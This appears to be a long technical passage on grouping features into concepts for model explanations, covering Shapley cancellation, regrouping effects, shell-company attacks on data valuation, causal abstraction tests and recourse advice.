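A small total can mean either that large positive and negative parts cancel or that every part is small. Liu, Ganguli and colleagues (2026), in *Revealing Pathway Interactions in Network Computations with Complete Path Contribution*, found both cases in small networks that recognise handwritten digits. One unit was active on images of a 3 but contributed almost nothing to the network's score for "3". The researchers divided its influence into 16,384 paths through the later layers and found strong positive and negative paths that nearly cancelled. Other units had little influence because all their paths were weak.

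Liu and colleagues invert the ratio, dividing gross by net, so larger numbers mean more cancellation. Their ratio roughly tripled when they divided a unit's influence into 16,384 paths instead of 128 connections. Splitting hospital codes has the same effect. If the 5 points for heart failure consist of +7 for the diagnosis and −2 for its mild stage, the heart's gross total becomes 13 and the net-to-gross ratio falls from 1/9 to 1/13. Ratios are therefore comparable only between concepts whose features are about equally detailed.

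Summing can also hide a concept that affects the output. In *How Faithful Is Attribution for Sales Forecasting?*, Kechyn (2026) used SHAP values to explain a network that forecasts grocery sales for 174,685 combinations of shop and product. For a product that was almost always on promotion, the summed values could give promotions a share of nearly zero, falsely implying that the model ignored them. Kechyn blames opposite signs within a group and groups with very few inputs, but doesn't report how often this happened.

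Kechyn's alternative starts with neutral values for all the inputs, reveals one group at a time and records each change in the forecast. The changes add up exactly, but their sizes depend on the order in which the groups are revealed. For a patient with all three features of the invented score, revealing the heart features first gives heart 1 and kidney 8, while revealing kidney disease first gives heart 7 and kidney 2. Kechyn found that masking inputs from most to least important changed forecasts faster than masking them at random, but that test ranked single inputs, so it doesn't validate the bars for groups.

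When a group's contributions sum to nearly zero, withholding the whole group and running the model again is a useful check. If the output changes a lot, the sum is misleading. If the output barely changes and the gross total is large, the contributions offset each other.

The net-to-gross ratio misses cancellation within a single feature's score. *Regional Explanations* (2026) points out that a feature that influences a decision can have a Shapley value of zero if its effects in different combinations cancel. Suppose the three-way interaction in the invented score were worth 12 points instead of 6. The drug would then change the score by −4 in four of the six orders and by +8 in the other two, for an average of 0. Yet removing it from a patient with all three features would lower the score from 15 to 7. The heart features would have Shapley values of 9 and 0, so their ratio would be 1 and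 the check would not detect the cancellation. Recording the range of changes, here −4 to +8, would reveal it.

Even a complete list of feature scores may not make it obvious that two features cancelled each other out. *The Struggles of Feature-Based Explanations* (2020) describes a model built to give smell, appearance and taste equal weight. In one text, "good smell" and "bad taste" cancelled exactly, but the Shapley values were 0.15 for smell and only 0.03 for taste. The paper suggests that users may want to see this cancellation. *Learning Important Features Through Propagating Activation Differences* (2017) offers a partial remedy, which is to measure the effect of the positive terms without the negative ones and vice versa. This makes cancellations easier to find, but it can also give credit to noise that was too weak to affect the output.

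### Large groups of unimportant features

Ranking concepts by the sum of the absolute values of their features' contributions prevents positive and negative contributions from cancelling, but it can rank a concept highly just because it contains many features.

Suppose a concept has 20 irrelevant codes, and each contributes +0.1 or −0.1 at random. Their absolute values always add up to 2.0, so the concept ranks above a single feature worth 1.5. If the signed values are added first, the positive and negative ones mostly cancel, and the size of the total is about 0.35 on average. The concept would then rank above the single feature for only about one patient in 2,500.

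Adding signed values first reduces the effect of group size but doesn't remove it. With 80 such codes, the absolute total rises from 2.0 to 8.0, and the average magnitude of the signed total rises from 0.35 to about 0.71.

Ranking concepts over many patients adds another choice. Suppose a concept's two features contribute +3 and −1 for one patient and −3 and +1 for another. There are three ways to summarise this:

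| Calculation | Concept's importance |
|---|---|
| Take absolute values, add them for each patient, then average | 4 |
| Add signed values for each patient, take the absolute total, then average | 2 |
| Average the signed values over both patients | 0 |

The middle row is usually the best choice for ranking concepts, because it matches the bars that each patient's chart would show. The bottom row shows whether the concept tends to raise or lower predictions. Krell, Kamangir and colleagues (2023), in *Aggregation strategies to improve XAI for geoscience models*, studied a network that forecasts coastal fog. They wanted to know which direction dominated in each kind of outcome, so they added signed values across cases, while acknowledging that some might cancel.

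The hospital study that introduced feature packing also adds signed values within each patient. It then measures importance by how much the totals vary between patients. For two features:

importance of the group = Var(φ₁) + Var(φ₂) + 2 Cov(φ₁, φ₂)

If a group has two features whose contributions each have a variance of 1, the group's importance is 4 when the contributions always match, 2 when they are unrelated and 0 when they are exact opposites. *Explanation of Machine Learning Models Using Shapley Additive Explanation* says that a group's importance is larger than the sum of its features' importances, but this is true only when the covariance between the contributions is positive.

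The study's own example shows that a large group's high rank can be justified. In a model of 1,534 patients with strokes caused by blocked blood vessels, ten scores for activities of daily living were first ranked separately among the important features. When grouped, they ranked second and were about as important as the main measure of stroke severity. The ten scores were correlated, so grouping them revealed an influence that had been split among them.

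To distinguish such a group from noise, the developer can compare it with random groups of the same size. If 1,000 random sets of 20 codes typically score about 2.0, a concept with 20 codes and a score of 2.0 is unremarkable. Dividing each score by the number of features is simpler, but it can understate a concept that has one strong feature. A concept with one feature worth 1.5 and 19 worth nothing would score only 0.075, although the model clearly uses it.

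### Moving the boundaries

An explanation can also change when someone redraws the categories. Hwang, Bell and colleagues (2025) tested this in *SHAP-based Explanations are Sensitive to Feature Representation*, using two sets of US survey records from Virginia. On the first set (46,144 records), a model predicted whether a person earned more than $50,000 a year. On the second (25,524 records), another model predicted whether a person had public health insurance. Both models combined many decision trees. Each race category had its own yes-or-no column, and the researchers added up the columns' scores, which in effect made race a small concept.

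In one set of experiments, a new model was trained each time the categories were changed. Grouping ages into bands in the income data made age less important, especially when there were few bands. Its rank changed by as much as 20 places for some people, in a ranking that was long because categories of other features had their own columns. Among people for whom age had ranked first, it often fell three to five places.

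Replacing the racial categories with "Asian" and "everyone else" reduced the average importance of race, and race ranked first for far fewer people. But for those few, its average score was higher than before, which an average across everyone would hide.

The explanations in these results may still be correct. A model that receives only broad age bands has less information about age, just as a hospital model loses detail when it receives coarse disease groups. The age-band model may therefore rely less on age, in which case a smaller bar for age is correct.

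The other experiments are more worrying, because Hwang and colleagues kept the model fixed and changed only the data used for the explanation. In the income data, they divided ages into 12 bands of equal width and replaced one person's age with the median age in the band. The weight of age fell from 0.99 to 0.37, and its rank fell from first to fifth. Another passage in the paper gives the original weight as −0.59, so the size of the drop is uncertain. For a 22-year-old in the insurance data, grouping made the contribution of age negligible.

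Suppose a lender's model subtracts 1 point for anyone under 25, and an explanation of the model groups ages into bands and replaces each age with its band's median. If the median in the 20–29 band is 26, the explanation treats a 22-year-old as 26 and omits the penalty, even though the lender's decision still includes it.

Merging racial categories had a similar effect. When the researchers put White and Black people in one category and everyone else in another, race became much less important on both datasets, and its importance fell close to zero on the insurance data. They suspect that being White was a strong signal on its own and that the merger diluted it.

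Hwang and colleagues imagine a company that chooses age bands to hide a model's use of age from an auditor. They wrote a program to search for bands that would push age down the ranking. The bands it found usually hid age better than bands of equal width did, although age moved back towards its original rank as the number of bands grew.

The researchers also measured *fidelity*, the percentage of people for whom the explanation's scores still added up to the model's original yes-or-no prediction:

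| Categories used in the explanation | Income | Health insurance |
|---|---|---|
| Age in 2 bands | 88.6% | 94.4% |
| Age in 3 bands | 91.4% | 96.0% |
| Age in 7 bands | 94.6% | 97.4% |
| White and Black / Asian and other | 98.1% | 98.0% |
| White / Black, Asian and other | 98.6% | 99.6% |
| White / Black / Asian and other | 99.7% | 99.7% |

The age figures are for the bands that the program chose. The merger that made race almost disappear from the insurance explanations still had a fidelity of 98.0%. Fidelity can't detect this problem because it checks only the total of the contributions. Contributions of 3 and −1 have the same total as 0.5 and 1.5, but the first feature matters more in one explanation and the second matters more in the other.

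A better check is to explain the model using the exact inputs it received and group the scores afterwards. If age has a much larger bar than in the banded explanation, the bands hid its contribution. An auditor would need the original data to do this, and Hwang and colleagues recommend that audits cover how companies prepare data. They considered age and race separately and tried only a few racial groupings, so their experiments don't show how large the effect could become with many features.

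Grouping scores after they are computed doesn't change the model's inputs, but the choice of groups still affects what the explanation shows. Suppose age contributes −1.5 to a loan applicant's score and length of credit history contributes +1.3. A lender who groups both under "customer profile" can report a contribution of only −0.2, which hides the large effect of age. The net-to-gross ratio, 0.2/2.8 or about 0.07, shows that the two contributions nearly cancel. The lender could also prevent the problem by always giving age its own bar in the chart.

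### Splitting groups to gain credit

Research on paying for training data has found another way to manipulate group scores. In this setting, the Shapley calculation divides a model's performance among the people or companies that supplied the data, rather than one prediction among features. Lee, Tang and colleagues (2025) show in *Faithful Group Shapley Value* that a company can often increase its total share by splitting its data among several subsidiaries. They call this a *shell company attack*.

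Suppose companies A and B each supply two equally useful records. A model's performance is 8 when trained on one record, 12 on two, 14 on three and 15 on all four. If each company counts as one player, each gets half of 15, or 7.5. Now A splits into two subsidiaries with one record each, leaving the data unchanged. B's contribution is 12 if it comes first, 14 − 8 = 6 if it comes second and 15 − 12 = 3 if it comes last. B's average falls to 7, so A's subsidiaries get 8 between them.

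The attack works on average when performance U(s) with s records satisfies

U(s + 3) − 3U(s + 2) + 3U(s + 1) − U(s) > 0

In the example, starting from no records, this is 14 − 36 + 24 − 0 = 2. The condition holds when each extra record helps less than the one before and this decline gradually slows, a common pattern in machine learning. Other patterns can reverse the result. For example, if performance with one to four records were 0, 1, 2 and 2, splitting A would reduce its total from 1 to 2/3.

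Lee and colleagues propose calculating a Shapley value for each record and adding up the values for each company. In the first example, each record gets 3.75, so A gets 7.5 whether or not it splits. They prove that this is the only method that satisfies four standard fairness conditions, adapted for groups, and a fifth condition that a group's value must not depend on how the other records are grouped. They call the fifth condition "faithfulness", but it does not concern whether an explanation matches a model.

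They also tested the method on records from 442 people with diabetes, which they grouped in seven ways by sex, age and body mass index. With ordinary group values, the young, middle-aged and old groups each ranked first under at least one grouping. With summed values, the young group always ranked first. The rankings measure how useful each group's records were for training, so they don't show that youth had the largest effect on anyone's prediction.

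Summing works only if the records are fixed. In *Quotient Semivalues for False-Name-Resistant Data Attribution*, Burnat and Davidson (2026) prove that no payment rule can always give each account its exact Shapley value and also stop people from gaining by opening extra accounts. In their example, two providers' data are worth 1 together and nothing separately, so each provider gets 1/2. If the first provider splits its data between two accounts and all three accounts are necessary, each account gets 1/3, which raises the first provider's total to 2/3.

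Burnat and Davidson group similar records before calculating payments. In one experiment, a provider who duplicated records across several accounts received 1.74 times what they would have earned honestly under the ordinary Shapley value, but 0.96 times with this method. Grouping similar records didn't help when the provider split distinct records between accounts, because nothing in the records linked the accounts.

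Both papers are about payments, but the same arithmetic applies to explanations. Recording the same facts in different features can change a concept's summed value, as with the late-payment counts. Regrouping the other concepts can change the concept's group value. Neither calculation avoids both problems, so the usual remedy for the shell company attack does not justify preferring summed values in every explanation.

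Hidden ownership is mostly not a problem here, because a hospital knows which codes describe heart failure, and the codes are not people who could open extra accounts to earn money. The condition about training performance also doesn't apply directly, because adding features need not produce steadily smaller gains in a model's output. The developer can check for a splitting effect by merging near-duplicate features into one player and recalculating the scores.

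### Testing several groupings

A more general test is to calculate the explanation under several reasonable groupings and report what changes. Krell and colleagues did this for the fog model, whose input was a grid with 32 × 32 positions and 384 layers of weather data. They compared explanations based on five broad physical groups, such as wind and humidity, with explanations based on the 384 separate layers and on small regions inside each layer. Different groupings could lead users to opposite conclusions about which inputs mattered.

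Krell and colleagues conclude that relying on one grouping is misleading, but they don't treat every disagreement between groupings as an error. A single point on the map may have little effect while a whole region matters, which suggests that the network has learned a pattern at the larger scale. To compare groupings, they summed the finer importance scores within each broader group and checked whether the rankings agreed. They also cite a warning against assuming that an explanation is right because it matches expectations.

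The test is easy to try on the invented risk score. For the patient with all three features, the developer could group them by organ, separate diagnoses from treatments, or leave them ungrouped:

| Grouping | Group Shapley values |
|---|---|
| By organ | Heart failure and drug 4, kidney disease 5 |
| Diagnoses and treatments | Heart failure and kidney disease 10, drug −1 |
| Ungrouped | Heart failure 7, drug −2, kidney disease 4 |

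A fair report would say that kidney disease ranks above the heart features when the score is grouped by organ, but below heart failure when each feature has its own bar. Switching between summing and group values can also change the ranking, as it did for this patient earlier, so the developer should use one calculation throughout, with the same model and comparison records.

Some of the change may be random. *Explanation Multiplicity in SHAP* (2026) notes that repeated runs can give different explanations for the same person and model if they draw different comparison records, so the developer should run each grouping several times. If a kidney bar varies between 3.8 and 4.2 under one grouping and moves to about 5 under another, the grouping probably caused the change. If it varies between 3 and 6 under one grouping, the developer needs more comparison records before drawing a conclusion.

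It also matters who chooses the alternative groupings and when. A company that tries 50 groupings and reports only the three that agree has tested very little. In medicine, established lists such as phecodes and CCS provide alternatives that were not designed to make the model look good. In other fields, the developer can ask experts for two or three groupings before calculating any scores.

An explanation can be wrong even when different groupings agree. For example, regrouping can't detect concept leakage, because the extra information stays inside the concept's value. It also doesn't show that removing the drug would lower this patient's score, even though the drug's own bar is negative.

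## Whether a concept supports conclusions about causes and actions

A patient who reads "your cholesterol raised your risk" will probably try to lower their cholesterol. The bar in the chart doesn't justify this, because it only compares the patient's prediction with a baseline. Advice requires knowing what would happen if somebody changed the concept, and that effect can differ from what the bar suggests. In the invented risk score described earlier, the heart drug had a bar of −2, yet removing the drug lowered the patient's score. Grouping adds another problem, because people can change a concept in several ways, which may have opposite effects.

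### Total cholesterol

Total cholesterol is mainly the sum of LDL and HDL cholesterol. *Causal Models with Constraints* (2023) gives the standard view that LDL contributes to the buildup of plaque in arteries and HDL helps to clear LDL away. (A third kind also counts towards the total, but it doesn't affect the argument.) Suppose a model calculates

risk score = 2 × LDL − HDL

The numbers are invented, and researchers dispute whether HDL itself protects the heart, partly because drugs that raise it have mostly failed to prevent heart attacks. Two patients with the same total can have different scores:

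| Patient | LDL | HDL | Total | Score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 3.5 | 1.5 | 5.0 | 5.5 |
| B | 3.0 | 2.0 | 5.0 | 4.0 |

Raising total cholesterol by 1 adds 2 points to the score if the increase is all LDL and subtracts 1 point if it is all HDL. The effect of lowering it also depends on how much of the change is LDL and how much is HDL. A diet that cuts LDL by 0.8 and HDL by 0.2 lowers the score by 1.4, while a diet that cuts LDL by 0.2 and HDL by 0.8 raises it by 0.4. Both diets lower the total by 1, so the advice "lower your total cholesterol" could mean either one.

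Spirtes and Scheines, in *Causal Inference of Ambiguous Manipulations*, call this an *ambiguous manipulation*: setting a variable to a chosen value leaves open the values of the underlying causes. In their hypothetical example, HDL and LDL are each either high or low, and the total is "medium" when exactly one of them is high:

| HDL | LDL | Total | Risk of heart disease |
|---|---|---|---|
| Low | Low | Low | 40% |
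| High | Low | Medium | 10% |
| Low | High | Medium | 80% |
| High | High | High | 30% |

Bringing someone's total cholesterol to medium could therefore result in a heart disease risk of 10% or 80%. Observing the population doesn't help much, because with the frequencies that Spirtes and Scheines assume, about 61% of people with a medium total have heart disease, which matches neither figure. A randomised trial could be even more misleading, because it would give one precise answer for the diet it used and no sign that another diet would reverse the result. *Causal Consistency of Structural Equation Models* (Rubenstein, Weichwald and colleagues, 2017) reports that this problem arose in real experiments, where some diets that raised total cholesterol appeared to reduce heart disease and others appeared to increase it.

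Spirtes and Scheines describe another case, in which changing total cholesterol has a definite effect on heart disease because the risk is 10%, 30% or 80% for a low, medium or high total, whatever the total consists of. Changing the total still has no definite effect on a second disease that only HDL causes. A concept can therefore support conclusions about one outcome and not about another.

More data or a better algorithm can't fix a badly chosen variable. *What is causal about causal models and representations?* (2025) analyses a version of the example in which total cholesterol and heart disease are correlated, and argues that neither "cholesterol causes heart disease" nor the reverse correctly predicts the effects of an intervention.

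### The condition a concept has to meet

Research on *causal abstraction* studies when a simple description of a system correctly predicts the effects of changes to the detailed system. For a concept, the main requirement is that changing it has the same effect however someone changes its parts. In symbols:

if τ(x) = τ(x′), then f(x, r) = f(x′, r)

Here x and x′ are two settings of the concept's features, τ gives the concept's value, r is all the other features, and f is the output. The rule must hold for every permitted setting. In *Abstracting Causal Models*, Beckers and Halpern (2018) equivalently warn against replacing several variables with their sum if equal sums can lead to different outcomes. Patients A and B show that total cholesterol violates the rule.

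Rubenstein and colleagues define the condition for a whole system of variables and call it an *exact transformation*. For every permitted intervention i,

τ(result of i in the detailed model) = result of ω(i) in the simple model

where ω translates a detailed intervention into one on the concepts. There are two ways to predict the result. One is to change the details, work out the consequences and then summarise them as concepts. The other is to summarise the change first and use the simple model. The transformation is exact if both always give the same answer. (The full definition compares probability distributions, since the outcome may be uncertain.)

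A stricter version, *constructive abstraction*, also requires each detailed variable to belong to at most one concept. *Causal Abstraction* (Geiger, Ibeling and colleagues, 2023) uses it to analyse neural networks. Disease lists with overlapping groups, such as phecodeX, don't meet this requirement as they stand.

All these definitions depend on which changes are allowed. *A Unified Theory of Scale* (2026) shows this for averages in a linear model. If people can change a group's members in any way, their average has a definite effect only when every member has the same effect. If people can only shift all the members by the same amount, the average always has a definite effect. In the invented cholesterol score, for example, adding 0.5 to both LDL and HDL always raises the score by 0.5.

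Beckers and Halpern give an example with 99 voters in three groups, where two advertisements affect everyone in a group in the same way. The three group totals are enough for a campaign that can only choose which advertisements to run, but not for someone who can change a single voter's mind, because that action corresponds to no definite action on a group. Medical treatments are often more like the advertisements. *Comparing Causal Frameworks* (2023) notes that variants of a treatment can share one variable as long as they lead to the same outcomes, so two brands of a drug could form a sound concept.

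### How much error to accept

Few real concepts meet the condition exactly. Beckers, Eberhardt and Halpern (2019), in *Approximate Causal Abstraction*, therefore allow an error of up to α. For a single concept, this means

|f(x, r) − h(τ(x), r)| ≤ α

where h is a prediction that uses only the concept's value and the other features. For patients A and B, the best single prediction is 4.75, which is wrong by 0.75 for each. If LDL and HDL could divide the total of 5.0 in any way at all, the score could be anywhere from −5 to 10, and the best prediction could be wrong by 7.5.

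The best argument for accepting some error is that science could hardly do without it. The ideal gas law is inaccurate for real gases but very useful, and climate researchers describe El Niño with a few variables that only approximate the underlying winds and sea temperatures. Beckers and colleagues also discuss the instruction "heat the room to 70°F". It is a good instruction because a heater with a fan spreads the warmth fairly evenly, even though someone could in principle produce the same average by superheating one corner and freezing the rest.

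The researchers take this into account by weighting each way of making a change by its probability:

expected error = Σ P(x | k) · |f(x, r) − h(k, r)|

Here k is the chosen value of the concept, and P(x | k) is the probability that someone who aims for k produces the setting x. Suppose 90% of patients who lower their total by 1 use the first diet, which lowers the score by 1.4, and 10% use the second, which raises it by 0.4. A prediction of −1.4 for everyone is wrong by 0.18 on average and by 1.8 in the worst case. The average may be good enough for planning a public health campaign. A doctor advising one patient should care more about the worst case, because a patient who follows the advice by using the second diet would raise their score instead of lowering it.

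Other researchers deal differently with the ambiguity about which detailed changes a high-level change stands for. *Compositional Abstraction Error and a Category of Causal Models* (2021) requires modellers to specify how people carry out each high-level change, and notes that restricting which diets are allowed affects the error of using total cholesterol. *Formalizing and falsifying causal pathways of rare events* (2026) picks one "natural" detailed change to represent each high-level change. In *Causal Abstraction Inference under Lossy Representations*, Xia and Bareinboim (2025) extend the definitions to cases where the detailed changes behind one high-level change have different effects.

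A broad concept can describe a cause better than a specific one. Geiger and colleagues cite the philosopher Stephen Yablo's example of a bird trained to peck at anything red. Saying that the target's crimson colour caused a peck is misleading, because the bird would have pecked at scarlet too. Similarly, if any kidney disease code would have raised a patient's score by the same amount, "kidney disease" is a better explanation than the particular code in the record.

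*Phenomenological Causality* (2022) is more sceptical, arguing that everyday causal claims often involve aggregates whose effects depend heavily on how people change them, so even a weak version of the condition may be hard to satisfy. In its example, X₁ affects Y₁, but Y₂ affects X₂. Raising the average of the two X variables through X₁ changes the average of the Y variables, while raising it through X₂ does not. This is a good reason to state the action along with the concept, but it doesn't make every concept useless.

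### Exchanging a concept's members

The condition suggests a test that a developer can run on any model that uses a mapping from features to concepts:

1. Choose a person, note the concept's value and keep all the other features fixed.
2. Find other people for whom the concept has the same value, and copy their values for its features into the first person's record.
3. Run the model each time and record how far the output moves.
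4. Compare this movement with the effect of changing the concept itself.

The output should barely move in step 3, because the concept's value stays the same. In symbols, the largest movement for a concept with value k is

exchange range = max f(x, r) − min f(x, r), over all permitted x with τ(x) = k

Giving patient A the LDL and HDL values of patient B lowers the score from 5.5 to 4.0, although the total stays at 5.0. That change is large compared with the effect of raising the total by 1, which ranges from −1 to +2.

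Many medical concepts are either present or absent. In the earlier score, 5a − 4b + 2c + 6abc, the "heart" concept is present if a patient has heart failure, takes the heart drug, or both. Without kidney disease, these three possibilities score 5, −4 and 1, so the exchange range is 9. With kidney disease, they score 7, −2 and 9, so the range is 11. "Heart" is therefore a poor basis for concluding what would change this score.

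A diabetes concept might support causal conclusions much better. Suppose it covers two codes that add 1.0 and 1.2 points to the score, and every patient with diabetes has exactly one of them. Swapping one code for the other changes the score by 0.2 points, while removing the concept lowers it by 1.0 or 1.2. It is then fair to say that diabetes raised the score by roughly 1.0 to 1.2 points.

Concepts with a lot of cancellation are good candidates for the test, but other concepts can fail it too. If one code adds 5 points to the score and another adds 0.1, nothing cancels, but exchanging them still changes the score a lot.

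Geiger and colleagues describe a similar test for the inside of a neural network, called an *interchange intervention*. In one example, a network receives two pairs of shapes and must answer "true" if both pairs match or neither does. The hypothesis is that certain internal units represent whether the first pair matches. For the input triangle, triangle, triangle, square, the right answer is "false". A researcher replaces the activity of those units with their activity on a second input. If the second input begins with two squares, the answer should stay "false", because the first pair still matches. If it begins with a triangle and a square, the answer should become "true". *Interchange intervention accuracy* is the share of such replacements after which the network answers as the hypothesis predicts.

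This is more demanding than amplifying a whole supernode, as in the steering tests on language models, because amplification changes all the features together without swapping one for another.

In July 2026, *Validating Causal Abstraction Metrics on Simulated Complex Systems* tested a related measure, which samples detailed changes that fit the same high-level change. The paper also recommends changing several variables at once, since changing them one at a time can miss interactions. The "heart" example has such an interaction, because its exchange range depends on whether the patient has kidney disease.

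Copying values from real people avoids impossible combinations within a concept, but the copied values may still clash with the rest of the record. Choosing people who are similar in other respects reduces this problem but also narrows the test, so the result may not hold for unusual patients.

### Criteria that are too easy to meet

The exchange test means little if the researcher can keep adjusting the mapping until the concept passes. In *The Non-Linear Representation Dilemma*, Sutter, Minder and colleagues (2025) proved that, under fairly weak assumptions, a sufficiently flexible mapping can match any neural network to any algorithm, with the mapping performing the computation attributed to the network.

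In one of their experiments, the task was to complete sentences such as "When Mary and John went to the shop, John gave a bag to" with the right name. Flexible mappings reached 100% interchange intervention accuracy even on language models with random weights, which had learned nothing. Simpler mappings were enough as training progressed, so a mapping's complexity does provide some information. But the researchers found no principled way to decide how much complexity to allow.

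Many studies avoid the problem by using only linear mappings. This assumes that networks store concepts as directions in their activity, and there is growing evidence that they don't always do so. *Parasite Features* (2026) shows that linear mappings can also go wrong by linking causally unrelated features in a way that imitates the variable a researcher is looking for. With a more flexible mapping, the gender of a sentence's subject appeared to control whether the verb was singular or plural. According to the paper, the real feature may still exist elsewhere in the model, perhaps in a non-linear form.

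*When Do Learned Blocks Preserve Causal Meaning?* (2026) points out that even if two models agree under all corresponding interventions, their agreement may not reveal where each concept is located in the detailed model. This matters to anyone who wants to switch off one concept without affecting the others.

The objection is much weaker for a fixed table of medical codes. Nobody adjusted the phecodes to make a particular hospital's model pass, so passing is evidence. But a developer can still influence the result by choosing the permitted changes and the tolerance. Beckers and Halpern show that two completely unrelated models can count as exact transformations of each other if the only permitted intervention is to do nothing. The developer should therefore choose the mapping, the permitted changes and the tolerance before seeing any results. For learned groups and supernodes, it would also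 help to repeat the whole procedure on a network with random weights. If the concept passes there too, passing is not evidence about the trained model.

### What changes the score and what changes the outcome

A concept that passes the exchange test has a predictable effect on the model's output. Its effect on the patient is a separate matter:

| Change | Model's score | Real outcome |
|---|---|---|
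| Fill in the parents' missing dates of birth in a child welfare file | Probably rises | The child is no less safe |
| Delete a kidney disease code from a hospital record | Falls, if the code added risk | The patient is just as ill |
| Stop smoking, when the model has no data on smoking | Stays the same at first | The patient's health improves |

A concept can support conclusions about a model's score without supporting conclusions about the patient. If a model uses only total cholesterol, replacing LDL with the same amount of HDL can't change its score, so the concept perfectly passes a test of whether the model treats the two kinds as interchangeable. Lowering the total also has the same effect on the score whichever kind is lowered, but the effect on the patient's heart depends on the kind. Any model that receives only grouped features passes this test, because it can't distinguish between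 the members of a group.

The two questions also need different evidence. Geiger and colleagues note that researchers can measure and change every part of a neural network with perfect precision, which they can't do with the weather or an economy, so a developer can run the model to find out what changes a score. Learning what would help a patient requires medical trials or other causal evidence, and the concept must meet the condition again, this time with the patient's health as the output. A chart's label should therefore read "raised the predicted risk" rather than "raised your risk".

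### Advice on how to change a decision

*Recourse* is advice on what someone could do to get a different decision from a model. *A survey of algorithmic recourse* (2020) distinguishes explaining why a lender rejected an application from recommending how to obtain the loan in future. In *Towards Realistic Models of Change* (2026), a homeowner named Mario asks why a bank refused him a loan and how he could get it in future. A chart of concepts can help explain the refusal, but recourse must recommend actions he could take.

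The simplest methods look for a small change in the features that reverses the decision. *Setting the Right Expectations* (2023) notes that this can produce useless recommendations, such as telling applicants to lower their age. Even sensible recommendations may be too exact to follow. *Shaping Human-AI Interactions to Provide Improvement Pathways and Balance Competing Objectives* (2026) proposes recommending high-level actions, such as dietary changes for someone who needs a healthier waist-to-hip ratio, instead of specifying how much each feature should change.

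But a high-level action is different from a high-level concept. Suppose a lender tells an applicant, "You use too much of your available credit." She owes $2,000 on a card with a $4,000 limit and has an unused card with a $6,000 limit, so she uses 20% of her credit. Paying off $1,000 would reduce this to 10%. Closing the unused card would raise it to 50%, even though it might seem like a responsible way to use less credit. "Pay off $1,000" is as short as the original message and much harder to misunderstand.

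One action can also change several features, as *Dissecting Performative Prediction* (2026) points out. It describes recourse as a search for the cheapest action that changes the decision:

choose the action a with the lowest cost(a; x) such that h(a(x)) ≠ h(x)

Here x is the applicant's current record, a(x) is the record after the action, and h is the lender's decision. A new job might raise an applicant's income but reset the length of employment to zero. A lender who considered only income could recommend a job change that leads to another rejection. *From Universal to Individualized Actionability* (2026) similarly warns that treating features as if each could change independently leads to worse recommendations.

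To give advice about a concept, the lender can list the realistic ways to change it, work out every feature each action would affect, and run the model on the resulting records. If all the actions improve the applicant's chances, general advice such as "reduce what you owe" is reasonable, preferably with an example. If some make rejection more likely, the lender should name the actions that help and warn against those that don't.

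## How much detail to show, and to whom

A loan applicant who wants to act on a refusal needs to know whether to pay off a card or keep it open. A manager who reviews a thousand refusals may only need to know how many involved "amounts owed". The same mapping can serve both if each can choose the level of detail. But the level people ask for, the level that helps them and the level the law requires can all differ.

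### What people in different jobs asked for

Zytek and colleagues' work with experts in five fields suggests that no single level of detail suits everyone. In online education, the most useful features were abstract concepts such as "participation", which combined hours of video watched with homework attempts, and "achievement", which combined test and homework grades. Instructors also needed to understand where these concepts came from.

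Surgeons in one study wanted less summarising. Researchers built models to predict five kinds of complications after heart surgery and worked with six clinicians who had an average of 17.5 years' experience. Shapley values for features such as a patient's mean heart rate were hard to interpret, and the original recording was often more useful. This makes sense, because a mean of 80 beats a minute could come from a steady heart rate or from one that swung between 50 and 110.

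Security analysts preferred the raw logs. Some malicious software generates a long list of web addresses and tries each one until it reaches the attacker. The model detected such software from features like the number of failed requests and the randomness of the addresses. But an analyst has to look at the addresses themselves to decide whether an alarm is real.

Zytek and colleagues explain these differences by distinguishing two forms of the same data. The *model-ready* form is the one that makes the model most accurate. The *interpretable feature space* is the information the model uses, converted into features people can use for their own task. The conversion often means undoing earlier steps. For example, a model might receive a person's income as 0.78 on a standardised scale, but the explanation should show it in dollars. Child welfare screeners also preferred the wording "the child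 has no siblings" to "the child has siblings: FALSE". Features can also be grouped, and the researchers suggest adding up referrals for physical, sexual and emotional abuse when screeners have too much to read.

Two of the properties they describe are especially relevant to concepts. A feature is *trackable* if a reader can trace it to the raw data, and *simulatable* if the reader could also recalculate it. "Test grade over time" is trackable but not simulatable, because it could mean the slope of a trend or the gap between the latest grade and the average. A "participation" score has the same problem unless the display gives its formula. Satellite engineers asked for another kind of tracking that would show which readings were real and which the software had filled in.

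These lessons come mostly from working alongside experts, so they are better evidence of what people want than of what improves their decisions. These preferences may also depend more on the task than on the profession. For example, an instructor who suspects a student of cheating would probably want the raw logs too.

### How many concepts people can use

In *Overlooked Factors in Concept-based Explanations*, Ramaswamy, Kim and colleagues (2022) varied the number of concepts shown to 125 people recruited through Amazon Mechanical Turk, a website for small paid tasks. Participants saw ten photos of places and guessed which of four categories an image model had chosen for each. Three groups, given 8, 16 or 32 concepts such as "bed" or "lamp", first marked which ones appeared in the photo, then saw a score for each category, calculated from their answers. A fourth group saw example photos instead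 of concepts.

| Explanation | Median time per photo | Concepts present that people recognised | Model's answer predicted correctly |
|---|---|---|---|
| 8 concepts | 17.4 seconds | 71.7% | 64.8% |
| 16 concepts | 27.5 seconds | 61.0% | 63.2% |
| 32 concepts | 46.2 seconds | 56.8% | 63.6% |
| Example photos | 11.6 seconds | – | 60.0% |

For the concept groups, the last column shows how often the option with the highest score matched the model's answer. Random guessing would match it 25% of the time. The researchers used only photos for which correct concept labels would have produced the model's answer, so all the errors in these groups came from people misjudging which concepts were present.

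Longer lists took more time and didn't improve predictions. Even the shortest list had little or no advantage over example photos, given how much results varied between people. In other crowd experiments, balancing coarse and fine concepts helped people estimate a model's predictions.

Participants in Ramaswamy and colleagues' study chose between explanations with 4, 8, 16, 32 or 64 concepts, after seeing how often each kind matched the model. Most chose 8 (28%), 16 (33%) or 32 (21%), and only 6% chose 64. The researchers recommend no more than 32 concepts per explanation.

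That limit is based largely on what participants preferred, since they could predict the model as well with 8 concepts as with 32. It also may not apply to hospital charts. Participants had to find each concept in a photo themselves, whereas hospital software can read the codes directly from a record. Doctors are more likely to have trouble judging whether the bars make medical sense.

### Explanations at several levels

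In 2020, Natesan Ramamurthy, Vinzamuri and colleagues, in *Model Agnostic Multilevel Explanations*, proposed a tree of explanations that goes from one person to everyone in the data. It groups people or machines that the model treats similarly, rather than features, so a developer could use it alongside concepts. Each person starts with a simple formula that approximates the model for similar inputs. The method then minimises

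approximation error + α × size of the weights + β × differences between linked people's formulas

The number α keeps each formula short. When β is 0, everyone has their own formula. Raising β increases the penalty for differences between formulas, so people share formulas in small groups, then larger ones, until one formula covers everyone. At a middle level, a lender might find that debt matters most for one group of applicants and a short credit history for another.

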